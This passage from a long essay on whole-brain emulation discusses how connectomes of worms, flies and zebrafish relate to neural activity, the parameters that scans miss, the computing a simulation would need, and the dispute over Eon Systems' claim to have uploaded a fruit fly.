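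The worm's peptide signals form a network of their own. In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) drew a first draft of it from existing data. An earlier laboratory screen had tested more than 55,000 combinations of peptide and receptor to find which peptides activated which receptors. The team kept the combinations that worked at low concentrations, which left 92 pairs of peptide and receptor genes. They then linked one neuron to another if the first expressed the gene for a peptide, the second expressed the gene for a matching receptor, and the two were close enough for the peptide to reach.

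Even with a strict limit on distance, the draft contains 34% of all possible links between neurons, compared with 2.5% in the synaptic map. Some neurons with no chemical synapses have many peptide links, and two types of neuron share 18 combinations of peptide and receptor.

The two networks overlap in 1,522 pairs of neurons, which is about 5% of the peptide links but roughly two-thirds of the worm's 2,300 or so synaptic connections. If the draft is right, most pairs connected by synapses can also signal by peptide, so the strength of a synapse may often be only part of how one neuron affects another.

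The draft shows which neurons could signal to each other, but not how often they do or with what effect. A neuron might make a peptide but rarely release it, so the network in use could be much sparser than the draft. However, the team's strict thresholds probably also excluded some real links.

The chemistry of the human brain is probably no simpler than the worm's, even though the worm has only 302 neurons. The worm has about 150 genes for known or likely peptide receptors, which Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues describe as similar to the human number. Most neurons in the mouse cortex, and possibly all, make several peptides and several receptors for them.

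### How far fitted wiring can go

A later model from the Princeton laboratory that ran the stimulation experiment makes wiring look much more useful. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes this fairly simple model, which allows connections only where the worm has synapses. The team fitted the connection strengths to part of the stimulation data and tested the model on worms not used in the fitting. Its predictions of how neurons would respond to stimulation matched the measurements 92% as well as repeat measurements matched each other. Versions with shuffled wiring did much worse, and adding extra connections didn't help.

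This is good evidence that most signals in the worm travel along its wiring, including many between neurons that don't touch. That is hard to reconcile with the poor fit in 2023, though the two studies used different models and measures of success.

But the model's connection strengths came from experiments on living worms in which researchers stimulated neurons one at a time, and nobody could do that to a human brain. The result shows that a connectome can work very well as the structure for a model when the connection strengths come from other data, but it doesn't show that the scan contains those strengths.

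The fitting may also hide some of the chemistry. If a peptide carries a signal from one neuron to another and a wired route also joins the two cells, the computer can strengthen that route until it produces the right response. The model would then be right under the experiment's conditions but could be wrong when the worm was hungry and released less of the peptide. Matthew Creamer, who worked on the model, told The Transmitter (*Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*) that wireless signals may be very important for any individual connection even if they are a minority overall.

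The 92% figure also measures how well the model matches what different worms have in common, so anything peculiar to one worm counts as noise. An emulation of an individual would have to reproduce some of those peculiarities.

### Similar wiring, different responses

Fruit flies allow a similar test in a much larger brain. In *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, Currier and Clandinin (2025) recorded how 43 types of neuron in the fly's visual system responded to random visual noise and flickering light, then compared the results with predictions from the connectome. The wiring predicted some properties well, such as whether a neuron prefers edges at a particular angle, but was surprisingly bad at predicting how much of the scene each neuron responds to. Neurons with wide branches did not necessarily respond to a wide area, although modellers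 often assume they do.

The team also tested the usual rule that a neuron weights each input by its number of synapses. A few strong inputs mattered far more than their share of the synapses would suggest.

*Testing the power and limitations of predictive connectomics*, a 2025 conference abstract covering over 90 types of neuron, reports that types with similar wiring did not reliably respond alike, though types that responded alike tended to have similar wiring. The published paper covers fewer types, and its abstract doesn't repeat this finding, so the finding deserves a little caution.

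In the talk *Testing the power and limitations of connectome based functional predictions*, Currier concluded that mechanisms outside the synapses must matter a great deal. This is plausible because two neurons with the same inputs but different ion channels could easily respond differently. But the failed predictions were simple, and a full model of the circuit, with feedback and the extra weight of strong inputs, might use the wiring to explain some of the differences. In The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, Clandinin said that models built from connectomes may give a sketch of what an area does without being reliable about single neurons. Such a sketch could be very useful to a biologist but would fall well short of an emulation.

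### Inferring a synapse's sign and strength

Researchers can recover some of the missing chemistry from existing images. In *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024) trained software to recognise which transmitter a fly synapse releases. The visual differences between synapses are often too subtle for people to see, but the software can learn them from neurons whose transmitter is already known.

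Software can identify a neuron's transmitter much more reliably by combining its guesses for several of the neuron's synapses. In the human cortex sample, it reached 87% accuracy for excitatory synapses. At that accuracy, a majority vote over five synapses would be right 98% of the time, if the neuron releases the same transmitter at all of them and the errors are independent.

The first assumption does not hold for some neurons. *Single-Cell Transcriptomic Reveals Dual and Multi-Transmitter Use in Neurons Across Metazoans* examined gene activity in 7,102 neurons from fly larvae. It found 612 with active genes for handling both GABA and glutamate, and 361 with active genes for handling both GABA and acetylcholine. A neuron may not release every transmitter it has active genes for, but if it does, a vote that must choose only one would be misleading. The software's predictions can also be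 uncertain. Held, Bisen and colleagues (2025), in *Aminergic and peptidergic modulation of insulin-producing cells in Drosophila*, treated every prediction that scored below 0.62 as unknown.

Even knowing the correct transmitter doesn't tell us whether a synapse excites or inhibits, because that depends on the receptor. Acetylcholine often excites neurons, but the worm neuron OLL has an acetylcholine receptor that lets in chloride, which inhibits it. Randi and colleagues found that OLL became less active when they stimulated a neuron that sends it acetylcholine. Peptides are harder still, because there is no robust way to predict them from images, as Nern, Lösche and colleagues (2024) note in *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system*.

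The strength of a synapse is easier to estimate from a scan, since large synapses tend to be strong. Holler and colleagues (2021), in *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, recorded from connected pairs of neurons in slices of mouse cortex and then found the same synapses under an electron microscope. Larger synaptic contacts produced larger responses. This is direct evidence for a relationship that modellers had mostly assumed, but it comes from one kind of connection under laboratory conditions. It doesn't show that size can be converted to strength in the same way for other kinds of neuron, or when a neuromodulator is present.

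Many fly models use synapse counts instead of size. Waitzmann, Fritz and colleagues (2025) point out that modellers must choose between the number of synapses and their share of the receiving neuron's total. If one neuron makes ten synapses onto a cell that receives 100 in total, and ten onto another that receives 1,000, using the number gives both connections the same strength, while using the share makes the first ten times stronger. The choice could completely change a model's behaviour, and the map doesn't show which is right.

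### What cell type can stand in for

Neurons of the same type tend to use the same genes, so researchers can infer a lot about a cell's likely channels, receptors and peptides from a label such as "layer 5 pyramidal cell". They could measure those molecules carefully in a few hundred cells of each type and apply the results to a whole brain. Connectomes can help researchers label the cells. Bae and colleagues report that connections can distinguish types of mouse neuron that look similar, and that researchers have started to match types defined by wiring to types defined by gene activity.

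This may be the most practical way to fill in ion channels, which no one expects to measure individually in 86 billion neurons. Its limits are easy to state. Suppose the amount of some channel in a neuron is

m = μ + d

where *μ* is the average for that type of neuron and *d* is how far this neuron departs from it. Inferring the channel from cell type gives *μ* and sets *d* to zero. If *d* is small, or averages out over many neurons, little is lost. A generic emulation could probably tolerate a good deal of error here.

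An emulation of a particular person is different, because some of what makes that person distinctive may be in *d*. A saliva sample taken before death would reveal the inherited part, including gene variants such as the version of COMT mentioned earlier. The rest comes from experience and wouldn't show up in the genome. If years of practice had changed the channels in a violinist's motor neurons, an emulation with average channels might know the piece but play it badly.

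Researchers could find out how much this matters by inferring molecules from images of a piece of tissue, then labelling those molecules in the same piece to check the result. The inference should be more accurate than simply giving every neuron the average for its type. Otherwise, it provides no information specific to the individual, however accurate it looks.

### Measuring molecules directly

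Researchers can also label molecules instead of inferring them, and expansion microscopy can already do this for about twenty proteins. Labeling is the obvious way to find electrical synapses, which fly connectomes still lack. Marder told The Transmitter that she expects researchers to discover a lot once they add these synapses, and a team at Janelia Research Campus in Virginia is developing markers for them.

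Twenty proteins would be far too few to cover everything, since there are about 150 genes for peptide receptors alone. A more realistic plan would be to label the proteins that best identify cell types, add a few important at synapses, and infer the rest. Nobody knows yet which twenty to choose.

Another approach is to measure gene activity. *Whole-Brain Co-Mapping of Gene Expression and Neuronal Activity at Cellular Resolution* (Marquez-Legorreta, Fleishman and colleagues, February 2026) introduced WARP, a method that links neurons' gene expression to their activity across the brain of a larval zebrafish. The team recorded neuronal activity while a paralysed fish watched moving patterns, dark flashes and looming shapes, and electrodes on its tail picked up the signals for swimming. They then fixed the brain, expanded it to twice its size in each direction, and labelled the RNA copies of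 selected genes in 14 rounds. Software matched each recorded neuron to its counterpart in the expanded brain.

According to *Reading the brain*, a blog post about the preprint, the data cover up to 41 genes in more than 238,000 neurons from three fish, and the matching is about 80% accurate. For most genes, neurons that expressed the same gene were active together more often than neighbours that didn't. This supports using cell type as a guide to function, though the strength of the relationship varied considerably between brain regions.

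WARP doesn't map the wiring, because twofold expansion is too coarse to trace the thinnest fibres. RNA shows which proteins a cell was making, but not which of its thousands of synapses received them. If a fifth of the matches are wrong, many neurons will be assigned a neighbour's RNA data. Those errors matter less in averages over a type of neuron than in a model of one particular fish.

Zanichelli and colleagues recommend combining activity, wiring and detailed molecular labels for a whole brain in one animal, but nobody has done this yet. Even if someone did, the activity recordings would miss most chemical signals, because fluorescent sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of neuromodulators in these animals.

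### What an emulation could reset

An emulation wouldn't have to reproduce every molecule as it was at the moment of death. Patients keep their memories and character through deep anaesthesia and through surgery that stops the brain's electrical activity, so whatever those procedures erase can't be essential to the person. An emulation could probably start with ordinary resting voltages, typical ion concentrations and no spikes in progress.

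The builder would have to do something like this, because an emulation that faithfully copied the chemistry of a dying brain would start in the state of a brain during cardiac arrest.

If an emulation starts with some of the brain's state slightly wrong, the rest of the brain will restore some parts of it but not others. A neuron's channels soon correct a voltage that starts a little too high, but if the number of channels is wrong, the voltage will settle at the wrong level, and nothing may ever correct it. Voltages, spikes and the transmitter in a synapse at a given moment are temporary, while the receptors at each synapse, the channels in each neuron and the set of peptides the neuron can release are mostly lasting.

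Hormones belong partly to each group. If a stress hormone was high on the last day of someone's life, the emulation could start it at a normal level, but would still need something to do the job of the glands that raise and lower it. Some hormones also start particular behaviours. In *Neuromodulatory connectivity defines the structure of a behavioral neural network*, Diao, Elliott and colleagues (2017) studied the sequence of movements a developing fly makes as it moults inside its pupal case. A series of signals controls the sequence, acting as hormones in the body and as neuromodulators in the brain. A model that held those signals constant might never start the sequence, even if every neuron were in the right place.

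The hardest cases are states that last for weeks or months. Someone who takes morphine every day becomes tolerant, partly because her opioid receptors respond less strongly. An emulation with typical receptors would react to a simulated dose as if she had never taken the drug. Losing her tolerance might be welcome, but resetting the chemistry behind a long depression or an old craving would change how she felt and what she wanted. It isn't obvious whether the builder would be curing her or creating a slightly different person.

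Some wiring is also less permanent than it looks. *Synaptic connectome of a neurosecretory network in the Drosophila brain* (2026) found similar connections among a fly's hormone-releasing neurons across three datasets, but its authors expect the connections to change with age, mating and feeding.

A synapse's readiness to change is a particular problem for emulation because it can depend on what happened there in the past few hours. It consists partly of small chemical tags that enzymes add to proteins and remove, sometimes within minutes. If those tags affect only the last few hours of learning, losing them would resemble the memory gap that people often have after a serious accident. If some of them also keep old synapses strong, the minutes between death and fixation matter much more, and an electron microscope would not show the damage.

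## Turning scan data into a running model

A connectome is in effect a very large table. Each row and column stands for a neuron, and each entry gives the number of synapses that the row's neuron makes onto the column's neuron. Most entries are zero, because most pairs of neurons don't touch. To run the table as a program, a modeller must add a rule for how neurons respond to their inputs, and numbers for how strongly each connection excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. The scan provides only some of those numbers, so modellers have to assume the rest, take them from other experiments, or adjust them until the model produces sensible output.

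### From a table to a spike

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, did this for almost the whole brain of a fruit fly. They used the leaky integrate-and-fire rule, the simplest of the spiking models described earlier. In their version, each neuron has a voltage *v* and a drive *g*, which represents the input it has recently received:

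dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

A neuron rests at −52 millivolts. Its voltage drifts towards that value plus a drive, which is input from upstream neurons that fades over time. When an upstream neuron spikes, the drive rises by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two cells if the upstream neuron is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. The neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts, then returns to −52 and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

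Suppose a resting neuron receives 100 excitatory synapses from neuron A, 80 excitatory synapses from neuron B, and 40 inhibitory synapses from neuron C. Its voltage must rise by 7 millivolts for it to fire. A spike from A raises the drive by 27.5 millivolts, but the drive fades with a time constant *τ* of 5 milliseconds, while the voltage follows it with a slower time constant *T* of 20 milliseconds. The voltage peaks about 9 milliseconds after the spike, having risen by only 16% of the increase in drive, or about 4 millivolts.

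| Input | Jump in drive (millivolts) | What the voltage does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spikes once | 27.5 | Peaks at −47.7 | No spike |
| A and B spike together | 49.5 | Reaches −45 after 5.4 milliseconds | Spike |
| A, B and C spike together | 38.5 | Peaks at −45.9 | No spike |
| A spikes twice, 5 milliseconds apart | 27.5 each time | Reaches −45 about 3 milliseconds after the second jump | Spike |

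When a neuron fires, the program looks up its row in the table and, after a simulated delay of 1.8 milliseconds, changes the drive of every neuron that neuron connects to. Some of those neurons then fire too, and the program repeats the process for all 127,400 neurons in the model. Simulating one second of a fly's brain activity takes about five minutes on one processor thread.

### A fly brain made of identical neurons

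Real fly neurons differ in shape, ion channels and receptors, but Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron in their model the same properties except for its connections and whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. Software had already predicted the transmitter at each synapse from the images. If more than half of a neuron's synapses appeared to release GABA or glutamate, which is usually inhibitory in flies, the team made the neuron inhibitory. They made all the others excitatory, including those that release dopamine or serotonin.

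The team took most of the other numbers from earlier work on flies and set only one itself, the 0.275 millivolts per synapse. It chose this value so that strong activity in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would make a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the proboscis, the tube a fly eats with.

The wiring was very informative. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and make a fly extend its proboscis. In the model, all ten responded to sugar, and eight could make MN9 fire. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the correct connection strengths, but in only one of 100 when the team shuffled the strengths at random.

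The model also made some surprising predictions that experiments confirmed. It predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would suppress feeding, although researchers had thought they attracted flies to food. The predicted effect was too weak to stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar. Shiu and colleagues activated these neurons in real flies with light and saw both results. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same cell, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 would strongly activate the cell, and recordings confirmed this. The smaller group also excites three neurons that appear to inhibit the cell, an effect that can't be inferred from those two synapse counts alone.

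Of the 164 predictions that the team could test, 91% agreed with experiments. Some press reports give 95%, perhaps because that was the model's score in one large experiment that supplied most of the predictions. The team activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and checked whether the fly lifted its proboscis. The model was right about 101 of them, but most types did nothing, so predicting "no movement" every time would have scored 87%. The model's positive predictions are more impressive than its total score, because it was right about 10 of the 11 types it predicted could lift the proboscis, though it missed four others. On the predictions outside this experiment, its accuracy was 84%.

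These percentages measure how often the model's yes-or-no predictions about feeding and grooming were correct. They don't measure how closely its activity matches a fly's, and Shiu and colleagues expect its firing rates to be wrong. They also cover only the small share of the brain's neurons that the experiments tested. Eon Systems later based its simulated fly on this model.

The model's mistakes also show what it leaves out. Its neurons are silent unless something excites them, whereas many real neurons fire all the time. Activating a neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, probably by silencing another inhibitory neuron that normally holds the movement back. In the model, that second neuron is already silent, so activating Phantom does nothing. The model also failed on a neuron called Usnea, which seems to work through neuropeptides, and the model has none.

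The strength of the synapses mattered less than their sign, meaning whether they excite or inhibit the next neuron. When the team made every synapse 30% weaker or stronger, and adjusted the sensory input to compensate, accuracy fell only to 85% or 88%. When it treated glutamate as excitatory instead of inhibitory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the share of false alarms in the large experiment rose from 1% to 16%. About a quarter of the fly's neurons release glutamate, which is usually inhibitory in flies, and no one can yet tell from a scan which of their connections are exceptions.

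### A visual system trained to see motion

Another way to get the missing numbers is to work out what task a circuit performs, then adjust the model until it can perform that task. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. Its model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.

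The wiring was fixed, but the team didn't know how quickly each neuron responds, what its resting voltage is, or how strong a single synapse is. To keep the problem manageable, they assumed that neurons of the same type have the same properties, and that all synapses from one type to another are equally strong. That left 734 unknown numbers, compared with more than a million without the connectome.

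The team then fed video clips into the model's light-sensing cells. A second, smaller network estimated the direction of motion in the video from the activity of the model's neurons. It received only one instant of activity at a time, so it couldn't detect motion unless the fly network had already done so. After each attempt, the computer calculated how a small change to each of the 734 numbers would affect the error, and adjusted them all to reduce it. Engineers train artificial neural networks the same way. The method works best when outputs change smoothly, which suited this model because many neurons in this part of the fly's brain don't spike.

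The team trained 50 versions of the model and compared their activity with the results of 26 earlier studies of real flies, concentrating on the ten versions that did best at the task. Some neurons respond mainly when light gets brighter and others when it gets darker, and researchers already knew the preference of 32 cell types. The models' typical prediction was right for all 32, and the single best model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted which cells are the fly's two main families of motion detectors, T4 and T5, although the team hadn't used any recordings of neurons in the training.

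Both the wiring and the training were necessary. Models with the correct wiring but random values for the unknown numbers correctly predicted whether neurons prefer brighter or darker light, but poorly predicted which neurons detect motion and in which direction. Trained models built using only which cell types connect, not which individual cells, predicted activity poorly. So did models that lumped the 64 types into a few broad groups, such as excitatory and inhibitory. A scan therefore needs to be good enough to identify cell types as well as connections.

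The result depends on two features of the fly's eye. First, the eye consists of hundreds of nearly identical columns, so Lappalainen and colleagues could combine partial maps into one standard column and repeat it 721 times. This makes the model a generic fly with no individual quirks. Second, they knew what the circuit does, so they could train the model to do it. A human frontal lobe does many things, and it is much less obvious what task would determine its parameters. Training for good performance would also tend to correct a person's weaknesses instead of copying them.

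### Why good fits can be wrong

In a real fly, a type of motion detector called T4c responds to upward movement. The 50 models all had the same wiring and were trained on the same task, but T4c preferred upward movement in one group of models, preferred downward movement in another, and had no preference in a third. The average error was 5.297 for the upward group and 5.316 for the downward group, a difference of less than half a percent.

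Recordings of neural activity may not be enough to determine the strengths of a neuron's connections. If two inputs to a neuron always spike together and have a combined effect of 10 millivolts, their individual strengths could be 5 and 5 or 9 and 1, and no recording, however long, would reveal which. The two versions would behave differently only if one input spiked without the other. In a brain, with trillions of unknown strengths and many loops, an enormous number of combinations may fit the same recordings.

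Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, measured how bad this problem can be. They modelled the circuit that drives a rhythm in a lobster's stomach as three neurons and seven synapses. Combining five or six versions of each neuron with five or six strengths for each synapse gave 20,250,000 circuits. They simulated every one and compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters.

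About 20% of the circuits made the neurons fire in the right order, and 452,516, or 2.2%, also matched the real rhythm on all 15 measures of its timing. These successful circuits varied widely. Six of the seven synapses could take any strength the team had tried, from zero to strong enough to overwhelm the receiving neuron. The seventh had to be weak, as it is in real lobsters. Conversely, circuits with identical synapses often produced completely different rhythms if their neurons had different properties.

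In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of simulated circuits can show that real animals are built with such different parameters. That is a fair objection to a claim about lobsters, but it doesn't help a modeller much. Even if all real lobsters used the same settings, a modeller who knew only the rhythm would still have 452,516 candidates. As Prinz and colleagues point out, testing them under different conditions, such as with a neuromodulator added, would probably eliminate many.

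Prinz and colleagues varied the synapses as well as the neurons. A connectome at least lets modellers fix the wiring, and *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) develops a theory of how much uncertainty remains. In a talk on the work, Beiran described an artificial "teacher" network that stands in for a brain and a "student" network with the same connections but different neuron and synapse properties. The student is trained to reproduce the teacher's activity, but the shared wiring often isn't enough to make the two networks behave alike.

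According to the talk's abstract on World Wide, a neuroscience seminar listing site, recording a small subset of the teacher's neurons can be enough to make the student's activity match the teacher's, and the theory can help researchers choose which neurons to record. Lappalainen and colleagues found something similar in the fly. When they kept only the models in which T4c preferred upward motion, those models also had the correct responses in two of the neurons that feed into T4c.

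These results are encouraging for animals, but less so for people. Artificial networks that perform one task are far simpler than a brain, and nobody knows what fraction of a human brain's neurons researchers would have to record. Even 1% would be 860 million neurons, while the best recordings in mice cover about a million.

Switching neurons on and off provides much more information than watching them. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that his team built a model of the fly's visual system before the connectome was available. The team silenced particular neurons in male flies, recorded how their courtship changed, and trained the model to reproduce those changes when the matching units were switched off. The connectome later confirmed some of the model's predictions. Cowley also warned that the more closely a model has to follow the connectome, the harder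 it is to train to match recorded behaviour. A model-builder who wants predictions may therefore have reason to let the model's wiring depart from the connectome. Someone building an emulation can't do that, and should probably treat the difficulty as a sign that the model is missing something else.

### Learning the rules in small animals

A human brain in storage can't be recorded or stimulated. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning how structure relates to function in animals that researchers can measure thoroughly, then using those relationships to fill in the missing numbers for larger brains. The plan would go roughly like this:

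1. Record and stimulate the neurons of a small animal, such as a larval zebrafish.
2. Scan the same animal's brain, with labels for important molecules.
3. Train software to predict each neuron's and synapse's behaviour from its appearance in the scan.
4. Test the predictions on another animal of the same species, using only its scan.
5. Repeat the process in mammals as far as possible, then apply it to a brain that has only been scanned.

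The best data for the first two steps will probably come from Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, a collaboration with Harvard and Google. The team has matched the wiring of one six-day-old zebrafish, cell by cell, to its brain activity during a range of behaviours. The wiring map covers about 140,000 neurons, along with glia, blood vessels and parts of the sensory and motor systems, so researchers can follow a signal from the senses to the muscles.

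The map isn't finished, and proofreading it will take about 35 person-years in total. Janelia is giving other laboratories access to successive drafts on the condition that they don't submit papers before December 2027, so independent tests of how well this fish's wiring predicts its activity won't come soon. The project also uses electron microscopy, which identifies few of the molecules discussed in the previous section, and the team mostly watched the fish's neurons instead of stimulating them one at a time.

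A rule that works in one fish might fail in another species. A six-day-old zebrafish has no equivalent of the six-layered human cortex, and a human donor might have seventy years of experience and a brain disease. Mammals can provide some of the missing evidence. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks* (2026) notes that the cubic-millimetre sample of mouse cortex pairs wiring with recordings for nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons. Researchers can also record from slices of living human cortex that surgeons removed for medical reasons. Neither source covers a whole brain, but both could show whether a rule from fish needs changing.

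Small errors in such a rule could matter a lot if they all point the same way. In the cortex, excitation and inhibition nearly cancel out. If a neuron receives 100 units of excitation and 95 of inhibition, its net input is 5. If the rule underestimates every inhibitory synapse by 5%, inhibition drops to about 90 and the net input almost doubles. Random errors of the same size would mostly average out across thousands of synapses. Shiu's model still worked well when the team changed the strength of inhibition by half, but its neurons are silent at rest and it was only tested on simple questions. A model of a constantly active cortex would probably be more sensitive to such errors.

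Recordings made before a person's death could provide an extra check on a model of their brain. Some patients with epilepsy have electrodes in their brains for a week or more, and anyone could leave brain scans and videos of how they moved and spoke. These data might show that a model is wrong, but they contain far too little information to set the strengths of trillions of synapses. Those strengths would have to come almost entirely from the scan and from rules learned from studying other brains.

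### How much computing power

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron in real time takes 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The low figures are for point neurons and the high ones are for neurons with five compartments. A whole mouse brain would need about 100 trillion operations a second (0.1 petaFLOP/s) and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One Blackwell Ultra AI processor is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need at least four to seven of them.

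Zanichelli and colleagues expect that emulating a human brain would need a cluster close in capability to xAI's Colossus, which had about 100,000 AI processors when they wrote. Applying the mouse figures to 86 billion neurons gives a rough lower bound of 0.03 to 0.34 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP/s is a thousand petaFLOP/s) and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. The El Capitan supercomputer's specifications exceed both figures. But the requirements may be higher, because synapses usually account for most of the computing and human neurons may have more of them than mouse neurons do. Modeling the biology in more detail could also enormously increase the computing required, as the 2008 ladder showed.

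Moving data is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. A typical program updates every neuron and synapse ten thousand times a second, and processors must constantly exchange spikes. Processing speed has roughly tripled every two years, while the speed of connections between chips has grown only 1.4-fold over the same period. Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives could cut the computing by a factor of a hundred or more, because most synapses are idle at any moment, though it helps less when many neurons are firing.

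Researchers have already run very large models. In 2025, a team that included the Allen Institute used Japan's Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The human-scale Fudan model mentioned earlier ran on 14,000 processors. Neither team had a complete wiring map.

Such runs show that computers can handle the load, but a simulation's size is not evidence of its accuracy. The shuffled version of Shiu's fly brain model had as many neurons as the original, with the same overall mix of connection strengths, and needed about as much computing power, yet it almost never responded to sugar. Similarly, a programmer could simulate 86 billion randomly connected neurons on Colossus, but the result would not resemble any person's mind.

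### Synapses that change

Both fly models keep their synapses fixed while they run, and the hardware estimates above also leave out long-term changes. A human emulation with fixed synapses might recall its childhood and hold a thought for as long as the relevant neurons stayed active, but it could never form a lasting memory.

To learn, a model needs a rule that changes the strength of each synapse. A common one depends on the timing of spikes. If the receiving neuron fires a time Δt after the sending neuron, the synapse strengthens by

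Δw = A e^(−Δt/τ)

where *A* is the largest possible change and *τ* sets how quickly the effect fades as the gap grows. If *τ* is 20 milliseconds, spikes 5 milliseconds apart produce 78% of the maximum change, and spikes 60 milliseconds apart produce only 5%. If the receiving neuron fires first, a similar formula weakens the synapse.

This rule is too simple for an emulation. It doesn't reproduce how synapses change when neurons fire in rapid bursts. It can also strengthen synapses without limit, because a stronger synapse makes its two neurons fire together more often, which strengthens it further. Brains have ways of preventing this, and a model needs them too. Learning also depends on neuromodulators such as dopamine, so the rule would have to include some of the chemistry that a wiring diagram leaves out.

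The extra computing is probably manageable, since adding one four-byte number to each of 100 trillion synapses would take 400 terabytes of storage. Finding the right rules is harder, because the scans that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so no one can scan the same brain before and after it learns something. Researchers can watch some synapses change in living animals, but Zanichelli and colleagues think tracking such changes reliably is largely beyond current methods.

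Mistakes in a learning rule also build up. Suppose a rule strengthened a group of synapses by an extra 0.1% each day, and nothing corrected it. The error would be too small to detect in an hour-long test, but after a year those synapses would be 44% too strong.

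## Testing whether a model is an emulation

On 8 March 2026, Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems, announced on X that his company had uploaded a fruit fly. A video showed a virtual fly walking around a sandpit, cleaning itself and then eating some banana, while a picture of a fly's brain flickered beside it. Millions of people saw the claim, and many neuroscientists rejected it. The dispute matters because the next such claim will probably come with an equally convincing video.

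### The Eon fly

Eon built its fly mostly from parts that other laboratories had published. The brain is Shiu's model, which combines the fly's mapped wiring with identical point neurons (Philip Shiu now works at Eon). The body is NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly with 87 joints that moves in a physics simulator. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the two take turns:

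1. Something in the virtual world activates sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, for example, and imaginary dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model works out its response over the next 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads a few output neurons that the team picked by hand. One called oDN1 sets the forward speed, DNa01 and DNa02 steer, another group starts grooming, and MN9 starts feeding.
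4. Controllers in the body turn those signals into joint movements for 15 milliseconds. This changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

Most of what viewers admired happens in the fourth step. The controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies, so the brain model only sets the speed and direction. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn commands from the brain into leg movements, and Eon's model has none of them. More than 1,000 neurons carry those commands down from the brain, and Eon reads only a handful.

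Eon compares these neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let you predict a lot about the car without simulating its engine. The comparison is fair, but an observer can't tell from the car's movements who or what is driving it.

The company's technical post is much more careful than its announcement. The team acknowledges that it chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, that 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours, and that the model largely lacks learning, hormones and states such as hunger. The fly's visual activity comes from the model by Lappalainen and colleagues, and the team calls this activity somewhat "decorative" because it barely affects the fly's behaviour. The team also warns against treating the demonstration as proof that structure alone can recover everything a fly does. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) adds that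 the fly can't form long-term memories.

Andregg also claimed "91% behavior accuracy". Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, complained to The Verge that Eon had never explained the figure. The number matches the share of testable predictions that Shiu's brain model got right in 2024, before the model had a body. If that is the source, it doesn't measure the virtual fly's behavior.

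### What the critics said

The most damaging criticism, made in the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, is that three rules could replace the whole brain model (if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise, walk forward) and the video would look much the same. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that even random signals could look like behaviour, because the controllers would smooth them into steps. The virtual world may also be so simple that only one action makes sense at each moment.

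Both critics wanted to see what was happening inside the brain model. For example, flies have a ring of neurons that works as a compass, with a patch of activity that moves around the ring as the fly turns. A faithful model should have the same moving patch, which no body controller could produce, but Eon hasn't shown one in its model.

According to *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), Andregg stood by his claim when The Verge put the criticism to him, but said that uploading isn't all-or-nothing and has "different levels". The critics reply that Shiu's model would then already have been a partial upload before Eon worked on it, as would any other model that uses real wiring. The idea of levels is reasonable. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven and specify which parts of the brain a model must reproduce at each, so someone can check whether a model qualifies. Eon is drafting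 its own framework for describing fidelity. Calling the fly a low-level upload is no more informative than calling it a model unless each level comes with a test that a model could fail.

Eon's fly also combined brain wiring, a visual model and a body from different animals, so even a perfect version would have been a generic fly, not an upload of a particular one.

Some of the criticism came from people connected with Eon. Kenneth Hayworth, who advises the company, said he had urged it not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026). Anders Sandberg, another adviser, was more enthusiastic and said both the successes and the failures would be informative. Shiu told The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

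### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues at the University of Washington released a virtual fly with the brain of a worm (*The digital sphinx*, 2026). They started with the connectome of *C. elegans* and connected 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random. A separate artificial network read the worm's motor neurons and sent commands to 42 motors in the fly's six legs. The team trained this network by trial and error (reinforcement learning), rewarding it for matching the movements of real flies. They never adjusted the worm's connections.

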